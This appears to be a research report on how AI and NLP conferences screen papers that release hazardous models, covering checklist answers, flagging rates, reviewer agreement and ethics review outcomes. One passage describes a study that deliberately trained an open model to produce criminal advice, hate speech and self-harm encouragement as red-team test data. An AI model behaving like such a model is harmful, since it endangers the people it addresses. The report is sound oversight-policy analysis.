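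Not all these authors necessarily dismissed the risks. A paper that improves the parsing of medieval Latin has no obvious route to serious harm, so its authors can reasonably answer "N/A". A "No" means that the paper does not discuss risks, not that the work is safe, and the authors may have a good reason for leaving them out. Jinnath and Zhao nevertheless describe the 17.1% as authors who claim that their work carries no risks and leave the reason blank. This group is small, at about 38 papers.

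Some of the "N/A" answers are still hard to defend. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, answered "N/A" on risks for a paper about detecting hate speech and gave no reason. The guidance specifically includes harms from incorrect results, and a hate speech detector's mistakes can get innocent people's posts removed, even though the detector is not a hazardous model.

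A "Yes" on A2 may not mean that a paper usefully discussed risks. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings and didn't mention anyone the work might affect. They did not have time to check how often this happened, so the 47% of papers with a "Yes" is an upper limit on how many usefully discussed risks.

### Does a short answer mean a bad one?

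Jinnath and Zhao judged the reasons by length, counting those of more than ten words as adequate and anything shorter as brief. They found 721 brief reasons and 213 empty ones. An empty box breaks the rules, but a brief reason can be good, as Jinnath and Zhao concede in their discussion of limitations. Their own appendix gives authors a model explanation for a "No" on licences, that the artifacts keep their original licence, but at eight words it would not count as adequate.

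Length is also a poor test for weak answers. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, answered "No" on risks for a paper on finding claims that need fact-checking, and explained, "We do not see any potential risks of our work". At ten words, this explanation counts as brief. One more word would have made it pass without giving a reviewer any more information.

A comparison within the same checklists is more persuasive. Authors who answered "No" to the question about AI assistants left the reason empty only 3.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the question about risks. Both questions are on the same form, so general impatience with paperwork cannot explain the whole gap. Many authors apparently found it easier to explain how they had used ChatGPT than why they had not discussed risks.

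Jinnath and Zhao report in their abstract that 6% of checklists contain contradictions, but their detailed results give 15.5% of main conference papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% of Findings papers. The higher figures are more credible because they are broken down by part. Part B had the most, with contradictions in 171 papers. In a typical case, an author would deny using or creating any artifacts and then confirm having documented them. A reviewer who reads only the first answer in each part could therefore miss a released model.

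To prevent contradictory answers, Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the detailed questions in a part once an author has answered "No" to its general question. ACL Rolling Review introduced a form with branching in October 2026, which should allow this. However, an author who wrongly answers "No" at the top of part B might then never see the questions about licences and intended use.

They also propose a minimum word count for reasons and closer scrutiny of answers about risk. A minimum word count would mostly produce padding. Closer scrutiny is a better idea, especially if reviewers concentrate on papers that release a model and answer "N/A" on A2. Nobody knows how many papers at EMNLP 2025 did both, because the study did not separate papers that release models from the rest.

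### A model trained to be toxic

*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what the checklist can reveal about a hazardous model. It reverses a training method in which a model learns to follow written principles of harmless behaviour. The researchers wrote principles that favour criminal advice, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and inflammatory misinformation, and trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model, to follow them. They aimed to produce toxic text on which safety researchers could test other models. In the abstract, they link to "resources" on the code-sharing site GitHub without specifying whether these include the trained weights.

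Fang and colleagues' paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 with a public *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026). The team answers "Yes" to A2, acknowledges the risks of generating toxic data automatically, points to three places where the paper discusses them, and describes the work as a defensive tool. Under B4, a question about personal information and offensive content in data, the team adds that its data is offensive on purpose. A reviewer who read both answers would know that the paper deserved a closer look.

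The same reviewer would not learn from the form whether anyone could download the model. Of the four checklist questions that concern a released model, the form includes only the one about risks. It omits B2, B3 and B5, which cover licences, intended use and documentation. According to a note at the foot of the form, ACL 2026 used only a subset of the checklist. This paper's form has 11 of the 18 detailed questions.

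Chong, Tang and Tung (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, completed the full checklist for an EMNLP 2025 paper that uses language models to generate misinformation as it might evolve when different kinds of people retell it. They answered "Yes" to the questions on risks, licences and intended use, giving only a section name each time. On documentation they answered "No" but cited a section, as if they had meant "Yes". A reader of the form learns where to look in the paper but not what the terms of use are.

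Suppose another group trains a model to write hate speech, posts the weights for anyone to download, and honestly answers every question on the full form.

| Question | Likely answer | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A2, risks | Yes, in the ethics section | The authors know that people could misuse the model |
| B2, licence | Yes, an open licence | The terms allow almost any use |
| B3, intended use | Yes, safety research only | The authors disapprove of other uses |
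| B4, offensive content | Yes, the data is hateful by design | The model learned from hate speech |
| B5, documentation | Yes, in the model card | Which languages and subjects the model covers |

B4 is probably the most revealing of these, although it is meant to protect people who appear in datasets. It works less well for disinformation. A dataset of invented news reports about a vaccine might contain no insults and name no private individuals, so its authors could truthfully report that they had checked for both and found neither. If they also answered "N/A" on risks, the form would contain no sign of the hazard, and a reviewer would have to spot it in the paper itself.

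Even the honest group leaves out the most important fact, who can get the weights, because none of the 18 questions covers it. An open licence suggests that anyone can download the model, but a team can attach the same licence to a model it sends only to people it has vetted. Now that the form has branching, ACL Rolling Review could add one question about access that only authors who have created a model would see.

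## How papers are flagged for ethics review, and how often

Even a revealing checklist answer has no effect until someone acts on it. Ethics reviewers rarely see a paper unless a technical reviewer or chair has flagged it, so a paper that releases a hazardous model gets only the usual review if nobody flags it. The largest conferences flag roughly 3% to 6% of submissions, and which papers they flag depends heavily on who reviews them.

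### Ticking the box

On the 2026 NeurIPS review form, reviewers reach the question about ethical concerns near the end, after they have scored the paper. NeurIPS gives them ten boxes. One is for no concerns or very minor ones, and another is for a clear major concern that needs no expert opinion. The other eight are for major concerns on which the reviewer wants an ethics expert's view:

- mistreatment of people who take part in the research
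- use of data without regard to privacy, copyright or consent
- poor or unrepresentative data
- safety and security
- bias and unfair treatment of particular groups
- deception and harassment
- harm to the environment
- threats to human rights, such as surveillance

The threshold for flagging a paper has risen at NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) told reviewers to flag "any questionable papers". For 2026, reviewers are asked to flag only significant concerns that would justify rejection if correct. Area chairs still have the older instruction about questionable papers, so a reviewer and an area chair could both follow the rules and disagree about whether to flag the same submission.

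The new threshold is awkward for papers that release models. A reviewer may think that a paper should be accepted but that its weights should be available only on request. No box fits this view, because the concern is more than very minor but the reviewer does not want the paper rejected.

NeurIPS also tells reviewers to take obvious problems to the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. One of its two examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The remedy is discretionary and can be either a revision for the final version or a rejection. This saves experts' time, but a paper with a hazardous model and no mention of misuse may never reach an ethics reviewer. The authors could fix the omission by adding a paragraph, without changing the download link.

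At ACL Rolling Review, reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs can all flag a paper, and ethics chairs then decide which papers need a full ethics review, according to its *Peer review process participants*. Anyone who flags a paper must write a justification instead of choosing from a list.

### Which category fits a hazardous model?

No conference's review form has a category for dangerous models, so a reviewer who wants to flag one has to choose the closest category. At NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, the closest was "inappropriate potential applications and impact", whose example was human rights concerns. "Privacy and security" was a weaker match because its examples were consent, surveillance and data storage.

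In 2023 NeurIPS added a category for failure to comply with its Code of Ethics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reproduces an earlier NeurIPS form that lists a lack of required safeguards as an example of this category. This was the only category that referred to how authors release a model, and the 2026 form no longer includes it.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has six categories of ethics concern. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) identifies four groups of concerns in the cases it studied closely: harmful applications; fairness and discrimination; responsible research practice; and privacy, security and safety. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still uses the category "inappropriate potential applications and impact" on its 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects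 of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

The categories that best fit dangerous AI models are those of FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its reviewer guide lists "dangerous materials and practices" and warfare alongside safety and security (FAccT, 2026), so a reviewer could easily place a model that designs viruses.

| Model | Nearest NeurIPS category in 2023 | Nearest NeurIPS category in 2026 |
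|---|---|---|
| Chat model that no longer refuses | Applications and impact | Safety and security |
| Voice cloner | Applications and impact, or privacy and security | Deception and harassment |
| Biological design model | Applications and impact | Safety and security |
| Model trained to write hate speech | Applications and impact, or discrimination | Deception and harassment, or discrimination |

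The 2026 categories describe the dangers better, but they split hazardous models among several categories. "Safety and security" will also include papers that release no model, such as one on a flaw in self-driving car software. So even if NeurIPS published complete counts by category, they would not show the number of hazardous models.

ACL Rolling Review avoids this problem by having no categories, but its test for a substantial ethical issue causes a different one. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines such an issue as one with "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. Posting weights for anyone to download is a norm in language research, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that an open release is acceptable even when the model is far more dangerous than most.

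### How often people flag papers

NeurIPS has published flag counts for four meetings. The counts appear in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a post by the 2023 ethics chairs (NeurIPS, 2023) and the fact sheet for the 2024 meeting (NeurIPS, 2024).

| Meeting | Submissions | Flagged papers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track only | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
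| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% |

NeurIPS (2025) gave the number of ethics reviewers in its fact sheet for the 2025 meeting, but not the number of flagged papers. ICLR's recent rate is similar to the 2024 rate. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, including 1,100 in 2026. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for that meeting, which makes the rate about 5.6%.

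NeurIPS papers are flagged far more often in the datasets and benchmarks track than in the main track. In 2023 the rates were 10.96% and 3.20%. The datasets track nearly doubled in size in 2024, but that explains little of that year's jump in flagged papers. If both tracks had kept their 2023 rates, about 700 papers would have been flagged, not 958. NeurIPS gives no reason for the rest of the rise.

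The 2022 figures are uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS gave 362 and 112 for the same conference in a table marked as preliminary. The 112 equals the 81 plus the 31 papers in which ethics reviewers confirmed a problem, so someone may have counted those 31 twice. The difference of 57 in the main track has no obvious explanation. The earlier counts would make the overall flagging rate for 2022 4.6% instead of 4.37%.

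### How many of these papers release a hazardous model?

None of these conferences reports how many flagged papers release a hazardous model. The best available substitute is the NeurIPS breakdown by category, which covers three years of the main track. A paper can be in more than one category.

| Category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Share of the 395 papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 | 30.9% |
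| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 | 23.0% |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 | 15.4% |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 | 9.9% |

The shares NeurIPS printed are all slightly too high, so the last column gives corrected ones. For example, NeurIPS gave 21.0% for applications and impact, but 76 out of 395 is 19.2%. The printed figures match what you get by dividing by 362, the previous year's total. The growth in the category counts from 2022 to 2023 is partly artificial, because 118 of the flagged papers in 2022 either had no category or were marked "I don't know", and in 2023 NeurIPS made reviewers choose a category.

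The 76 papers flagged under applications and impact were about 0.6% of the 12,345 main-track submissions in 2023. Probably only a minority of them involved hazardous models, since the category also covered surveillance tools, police profiling and other uses that reviewers found objectionable. This suggests that reviewers flagged roughly a few dozen hazardous models at most.

The true number could exceed this figure, because reviewers could have put a hazardous model under privacy and security, or under failure to comply with the Code. The three categories together would contain 220 papers, or 1.8% of submissions, if no paper were in more than one. The breakdown also leaves out the datasets track and all models that nobody flagged.

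The only classification of ICLR flags that has surfaced is second-hand. *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (root, 2025), a post on the CSPaper forum, describes slides that the organisers showed at a public meeting. The organisers had sorted that year's ethics concerns into groups. The largest was the legality of data, with 38 cases, and misuse and privacy were also substantial. The post gives no count for misuse, but it must have been below 38 if data legality came first. The unsorted concerns included attack methods without mitigation and many flags with no details.

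### Would another committee flag the same paper?

NeurIPS tested this in 2021, as part of an experiment on how consistent its decisions were. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conference picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two committees with separate reviewers and area chairs. The committees did not know about the duplicates. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under review.

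Committees flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other. Only three papers were in both groups. If the committees had flagged papers purely at random, the expected overlap would have been:

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) ≈ 0.6 papers

An overlap of three or more papers would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the committees were probably responding to something real in the papers. Still, each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the other flagged (3 of 23 and 3 of 22).

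With only three papers, the estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 23 is about 3% to 34%. But even at 34%, the second committee would have missed about two thirds of the papers that worried the first.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one committee can flag a paper by mistake and the other can correctly pass it. Among the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers read that year, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%. Removing 35% of each group leaves about 15 papers in one and 14 in the other. If all three papers that both committees flagged had real problems, the chance of a second flag rises only to about 20%.

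Acceptance decisions were also inconsistent, but less so. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement is easier on acceptance because committees accept nearly a quarter of papers and flag fewer than 3%. In practice, though, whether a paper that releases a hazardous model is flagged still depends largely on which reviewers it is assigned.

Usually only one of a paper's reviewers flags it for ethics review. Bengio and colleagues found that 97% of the papers flagged at NeurIPS 2021 had a flag from just one reviewer, although most papers had at least three reviewers. Only eight papers had flags from more than one. Nishi and colleagues saw the same pattern in 25 ICLR review histories, where typically one reviewer out of three to five raised the ethical concern and the rest discussed technical matters. NeurIPS is therefore right to let a single flag trigger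 an ethics review, since requiring two would have sent only eight papers to ethics reviewers in 2021.

### False alarms and missed papers

Many of the false alarms had little to do with ethics. Bengio and colleagues report that some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results badly. Others reported plagiarism, which the program chairs should have handled but which the form wrongly listed as an example of an ethical issue.

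NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags themselves can't account for much of the gap, since the chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds that year. Weak papers probably attracted more flags. But in at least one ICLR case that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it 4 or 5.

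Flagging was not much better in 2022, when reviewers left the category blank on 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers and the form gave them nowhere to write a reason. The ethics chairs had to check all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, so at least 103 of that year's main-track flags, about a quarter, were unnecessary. Luccioni and colleagues reported complaints from technical and ethics reviewers that nobody had properly explained what the flag was for.

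Missed papers are harder to count. Late in the 2021 review, the program chairs searched the submissions for certain keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. Some used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. Others were about surveillance or generating biometric data such as faces and voices. The organisers ran a similar search in 2022 and again found papers with clear ethical issues.

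The face and voice papers are directly relevant, but Bengio and colleagues do not report how many there were or whether their authors released any weights. A keyword search also finds only the problems the chairs think to look for. In 2021 and 2022 they searched for topics that had caused trouble before, and nothing in either post suggests they searched for chat models without refusals or biological design tools.

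### ACL Rolling Review's advice to flag less

ACL Rolling Review has been more concerned about unnecessary flags. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, warn that over-flagging burdens the review process and can delay valuable research. They complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive with the justification blank or filled with phrases such as "No ethical concerns". ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 papers flagged for the association's main meeting that year, 75 of which needed a full ethics review.

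Alikhani and Prabhakaran advise reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it lacks an ethics section or has an incomplete checklist. Reviewers who have already identified a problem with copyright, consent or transparency should raise it in their review instead of flagging the paper. They also should not assume a paper needs an ethics review just because it uses data or human annotators, studies ethics, or concerns a sensitive subject or a high-stakes field such as medicine.

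Most of this advice is sensible, but two parts of it make hazardous models easier to miss. First, answering "N/A" on risks in the responsible NLP checklist is not by itself grounds for a flag, even when the model is risky. Second, Alikhani and Prabhakaran accept that a dataset on a subject such as misinformation could have dual uses, but they do not think this alone justifies a flag. Their examples of what would justify one are work with marginalised communities and annotators who have to read traumatic material. Both examples concern harm to people who take part in the research, not to people whom others might later use its results to attack.

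The guidelines still allow a reviewer to flag a paper for releasing the weights of a model trained to produce hate speech, with no limit on who can download them, and to ask for a full review. But none of the examples describes such a case, and a reviewer who has just read several warnings against over-flagging may decide not to flag the paper.

### Would automated screening or training help?

Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs search submissions systematically for common ethical issues early in the process, and that they train reviewers in what to flag.

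Hazardous models are rare, so even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.6% of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, or about 130, released a hazardous model. That rate comes from the 2023 category count and could easily be wrong, but it shows the scale. Suppose also that the screen catches 90% of these submissions.

| | Screen wrongly flags 5% of other papers | Screen wrongly flags 1% of other papers |
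|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models caught | 117 | 117 |
| False alarms | 1,072 | 214 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 10% | 35% |
| Ethics reviews needed, at two per paper | 2,378 | 662 |

At five papers each, the 641 ethics reviewers of 2025 could write 3,205 reviews. If people flagged papers at the 2024 rate, those papers would take up about 2,360 reviews, leaving room for about 840 more. Only the better screen's flags would fit in that remainder. The reviews also take effort. Ethics reviewers in 2021 found that they usually had to read the whole paper to judge whether its authors had dealt with a concern.

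A keyword search would probably perform like the worse screen, because words such as "jailbreak" or "pathogen" appear in papers about defending against attacks or predicting outbreaks as well as in papers that release something dangerous. The searches in 2021 and 2022 worked because the topics were narrow, and the name of a withdrawn dataset is about as precise as a search term can be.

An AI model that reads the whole paper should do better, although the published evidence is old. The checklist assistant that Goldberg and colleagues tested found fault with every submission, so it would be useless for screening. Current models are much stronger, and a person could quickly check their answers to factual questions, such as who can download the weights.

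ICLR has shown that a conference can run this kind of check on every submission. For its 2026 meeting, it used software to look for references to papers that do not exist. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. So area chairs and then program chairs checked the results, and at least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it. People are more likely to disagree about whether a model is dangerous than about whether a reference exists, but the arrangement would suit hazardous models well, with software producing a long list and chairs cutting it down before any ethics reviewer has to read a paper.

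Confidentiality need not prevent a conference from screening submissions with an AI model. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to show submissions to AI models they choose themselves, but in 2026 it planned to give them access to an approved model for some papers. NeurIPS could use an AI model to screen submissions under the same conditions.

Training reviewers is cheaper, but its effects are harder to sustain. NeurIPS would have to reach more than 20,000 technical reviewers, and many people review for the first time each year. ACL Rolling Review's experience with justifications is discouraging. A few examples printed beside the box would reach more people than a separate guide. NeurIPS could mention a chat model without refusals and a tool for designing viruses next to "safety and security", and a voice cloner next to "deception and harassment". This would cause some extra false alarms, each taking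 a few hours of an expert's time, but missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody can recall its weights after release.

NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could also test whether the examples work by showing them to half of its reviewers and comparing the flags. Since 2021, nobody appears to have published a test of how consistently reviewers flag papers.

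## What ethics reviewers do and what decisions follow

A flagged paper normally goes to one or two ethics reviewers, who assess the concern and suggest how the authors could address it. Most of their known requests are for more discussion of a problem, and few are about who can access a model.

### Who the ethics reviewers are

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 with an ethics advisor and 22 reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness, according to a statement by its chairs quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). In 2021, it recruited 105 reviewers, many from outside machine learning. For 2022, Luccioni and colleagues invited 328 people, of whom 128 agreed. In 2023, NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers, and 76 people volunteered to write emergency reviews.

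Bengio and colleagues report that 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, 47 in harmful applications, and 34 in privacy and security. Yet reviewers flagged more papers for harmful applications and for privacy and security than for discrimination. NeurIPS used an algorithm to match papers with suitable experts, but none of its categories was specifically about biological weapons or computer attacks. A paper on a hazardous DNA model could therefore have gone to a human rights expert who knew nothing about viruses.

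The 2021 NAACL conference had a smaller committee of 38 reviewers and two chairs from 22 countries. NAACL (2021) made sure nobody reviewed a paper from their own country, to protect reviewers from repercussions. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* advise other conferences to do the same because institutions and governments may pressure reviewers.

In 2021 NeurIPS planned two ethics reviews for every flagged paper, but of the 264 papers in the final count, 202 got two, 48 got one and 14 got none. ACL recommends one ethics review per paper and two to four papers per reviewer, compared with up to five papers per reviewer at NeurIPS. The organisers of ACL's 2025 meeting aimed for two reviews per paper where possible and at least 150 active reviewers, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*.

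### What they judge

In its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, NeurIPS treats a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists and asks the ethics reviewer to "validate or disprove this claim". The reviewer also looks for concerns that nobody flagged and judges whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though the authors do not have to eliminate it. If a paper is flagged over deepfakes, for example, the reviewer would comment on how real the danger is and whether the authors' precautions are sufficient. NeurIPS expects reviewers to find no ethical problem in some papers.

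An earlier version, NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), came closer to the question of release. It lets reviewers who are considering misuse ask whether anyone can restrict the distribution of a system that shows unintended behaviour, or deactivate it. This wording suits a model on a company's servers better than a file that people have downloaded. It also misses many hazardous models that work as intended, such as a voice cloner that a fraudster uses to imitate someone's daughter. NeurIPS is more direct about datasets, and advises tighter control over the distribution of sensitive or biometric data.

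ACL Rolling Review asks ethics reviewers to describe each problem in terms of the ACL code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. Reviewers should not rely on the laws of one country, since the authors may work in another.

ACL Rolling Review also provides a sample review of a system that could identify someone, correctly or not, as gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way for the authors to avoid the harm and concludes that the best they can do is promise not to share the model, data or code. An ethics reviewer who wants a team to withhold its weights can therefore cite a precedent in the official guidance, although the example concerns exposing a vulnerable group rather than helping criminals.

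### When the report arrives and who decides

At NeurIPS in 2026, the main ethics review period ended two days before authors saw their reviews. A second period, for emergency reviews, ran from 22 July to 13 August, and NeurIPS warned that requests could arrive at any time during it. The discussion with authors ended ten days before that period closed. If someone flagged a paper in those ten days, its authors could have missed the chance to answer the ethics review or offer to restrict their model before the area chair made a recommendation.

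NeurIPS describes the main program committee's reviews as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. Ethics reviews only inform the committee's decisions. When it has rejected papers for gross violations of the Code of Ethics, NeurIPS has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

This division of labour has not always been clear to participants. During the 2022 review, people asked on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to manage its reviews, whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for an ethical problem alone. Luccioni and colleagues did not answer this in their report but planned to discuss it at the conference.

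ACL conferences give ethics reviewers a more formal role. Under ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, written for the 2021 meeting, the ethics committee recommends whether to accept each flagged paper, accept it on conditions, or reject it on ethical grounds. The program chairs make the final decision. They may have little time to consider the advice, since the 2025 schedule guaranteed them only 48 hours between receiving it and notifying authors.

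Some flagged papers never reach an ethics reviewer. The program chairs for ICLR's 2023 meeting sorted through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail (ICLR, 2023). The program chairs kept papers on language models and other generators with potential ethical biases if there was "no deployment and no immediate harm". This is a poor test for open weights, because a research team that uploads a checkpoint has not deployed anything, and the harm comes later, when someone else runs the file. The chairs could still send a hazardous model to the ethics committee under a catch-all rule for difficult cases.

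### What ethics reviewers asked for in 2021

The best evidence of what ethics reviewers write comes from Liu and colleagues, whose study of impact statements also covered 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. They coded the issues and recommendations in every review, and a review could fall into several categories.

| What the ethics reviewer did | Reviews | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
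| Asked authors to add material | 64 | 66.7% |
| Asked authors to identify or discuss an issue | 49 | 51% |
| Asked for steps towards mitigation | 26 | 27.1% |
| Raised a policy matter, such as missing approval for research on people | 21 | 21.9% |
| Described the issue as part of a wider problem in the field | 14 | 14.6% |
| Asked authors to remove content | 6 | 6.3% |

Even the 27.1% overstates how often reviewers asked for action, because Liu and colleagues counted requests to discuss mitigation as well as requests to carry it out. One paper presented an attack that recovers private training data. Its ethics reviewer would have preferred a working defence but was willing to accept a fuller discussion of possible protections.

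Reviewers made more concrete requests when they wanted something removed. They asked one team to drop an example attack, another to stop using a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and a third to cut experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. The second team agreed to replace the dataset, which it said it had used only because an earlier paper had.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since most of the suggestions required adding only a few sentences.

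The sample includes all the accepted papers that had an ethics review, but only those rejected papers whose authors chose to make their reviews public. Another 215 rejected papers, about four fifths of all the papers flagged that year, are missing. Some of their authors may have received much tougher requests. Probably few of the missing papers were rejected over ethics, because NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on those grounds in 2021.

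### If the whole field shares the risk

Some ethics reviewers argued that a conference should not block one paper over a risk shared by its whole subfield. One reviewer of a paper on conditional generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, accepted that people could misuse the technology but thought this was true of many similar methods and no reason to reject the paper. Another defended a team that had used two ethically disputed datasets, arguing that responsibility for using established datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors".

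Other reviewers drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. When researchers were told that their image recognition method needed too much data, they replied, in effect, that every other method did too. Their paper's ethics reviewer called this reply an important first step but did not think it dealt with the underlying concerns.

When many similar papers carry the same risk, reviewers have a good reason not to reject just one of them. Rejecting one of twenty similar papers on image generators would penalise one group and leave the other nineteen systems in circulation. Shared risk is a much weaker reason to leave a model unrestricted, because two voice cloners from the same subfield can differ greatly in quality, and so in how much they add to what people can already download. Having to vet users is also a far smaller burden on authors than a rejection.

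If nearly every paper in a subfield carries the same risk, a conference could set a common rule for releasing models from that subfield. Reviewers would then not have to decide whether it is fair to single out one team.

### Requests about releasing a model

Of the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues quote, only one mentions how researchers share models. It reviewed a paper on lip-to-speech synthesis, which generates speech from silent video of a person's face. The reviewer worried about surveillance and asked the team to add recommendations on responsible research in the area, giving "protocol for sharing models" as an example. The reviewer wanted advice for other researchers and did not ask for limits on the team's own model.

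The team replied to another ethics reviewer of the same paper by listing benefits of the technology, including clearer video calls in crowded places and help for people who cannot speak. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the team added the advice on sharing models.

Two other papers show how a review can discuss misuse without changing who gets the model. One was about voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Its ethics reviewer warned that white supremacists could use the technology to harass people, but Liu and colleagues quote no request to restrict access. The other paper introduced MERLOT, a model that learns from videos. Responding to an ethics review, its developers said they hoped researchers would use it but "actively do not want the model to be used for production purposes". Such a statement may influence a cautious company, but it does not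 stop anyone else who has the weights from using the model in production.

Bengio and colleagues list "data/code distribution restrictions" among the more substantial changes that ethics reviewers recommended in 2021, alongside new experiments and different datasets. They do not say how many such requests there were or which papers received them, and they do not mention model weights.

None of these accounts describes an ethics reviewer asking a team to gate, delay or withhold its own weights. They are all from 2021, so later reviewers may have been more demanding. Reviews on OpenReview could help show whether they were, but NeurIPS now publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to make the review public. A team that had to restrict its model might prefer to keep the review private, so even a thorough search could miss the most relevant cases.

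### How often ethics reviewers disagree

Bengio and colleagues compared the answers of ethics reviewers who had read the same paper. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue. The other reviewer disagreed in 42% of these cases, so reviewers were split on about 26% of all papers with two reviews.

The reviewers agreed more often than they would have by chance. If they had answered at random while finding issues at the same overall rate, they would have split on about half the papers. When one reviewer found an issue, the other agreed about three quarters of the time. Committees in the 2021 experiment agreed far less often about which papers to flag. Luck therefore matters less after a paper is flagged than in whether it gets flagged, though a conference that assigns only one ethics reviewer will still miss some problems that a second would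 have caught.

Reviewers seemed to disagree more about whether authors had dealt with a problem, but this second comparison is unreliable because some reviewers evidently misunderstood the form. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In 43% of these cases, the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately, so reviewers split on about 35% of all papers. But both reviewers also found no issue in about 35% of papers. Since 82% and 35% add up to 117%, there must be at least 17% of papers where both reviewers found no issue and at least one still indicated that the authors had not acknowledged it.

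### How many papers conferences reject or accept on conditions

Conferences have published scattered figures on what happens to flagged papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) gives the NeurIPS figures for 2020, and Bengio and colleagues give those for 2021. Most of the others come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in themselves.

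| Meeting | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | – | 13 | 7 | 4 | |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 | |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | at least 20 | 5 | 0 | |
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 | |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 | Recommendations, not decisions |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 | |
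| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 | More conditional acceptances than reviews |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 | |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 | Chairs' remark says none rejected |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 | The 51 includes minor issues |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | – | |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 | |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 | Chair unsure about conditional acceptances |

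The row for EMNLP 2021 cannot be right, since a conference cannot conditionally accept 145 papers after an ethics review of only 76. The two numbers may have been swapped, but nothing in the table confirms this. For EMNLP 2023, the 55 conditional acceptances, two rejections, 13 papers without issues, and 13 papers withdrawn or rejected early add up to 83. The two rejections may therefore have been recommendations that the program chairs did not follow.

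For NAACL 2021, the ethics chairs recommended 15 conditional acceptances and four rejections. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the actual decisions were seven conditional acceptances, of which six ended in acceptance and one in rejection. Other rows may also mix advice with decisions, so column totals would be meaningless.

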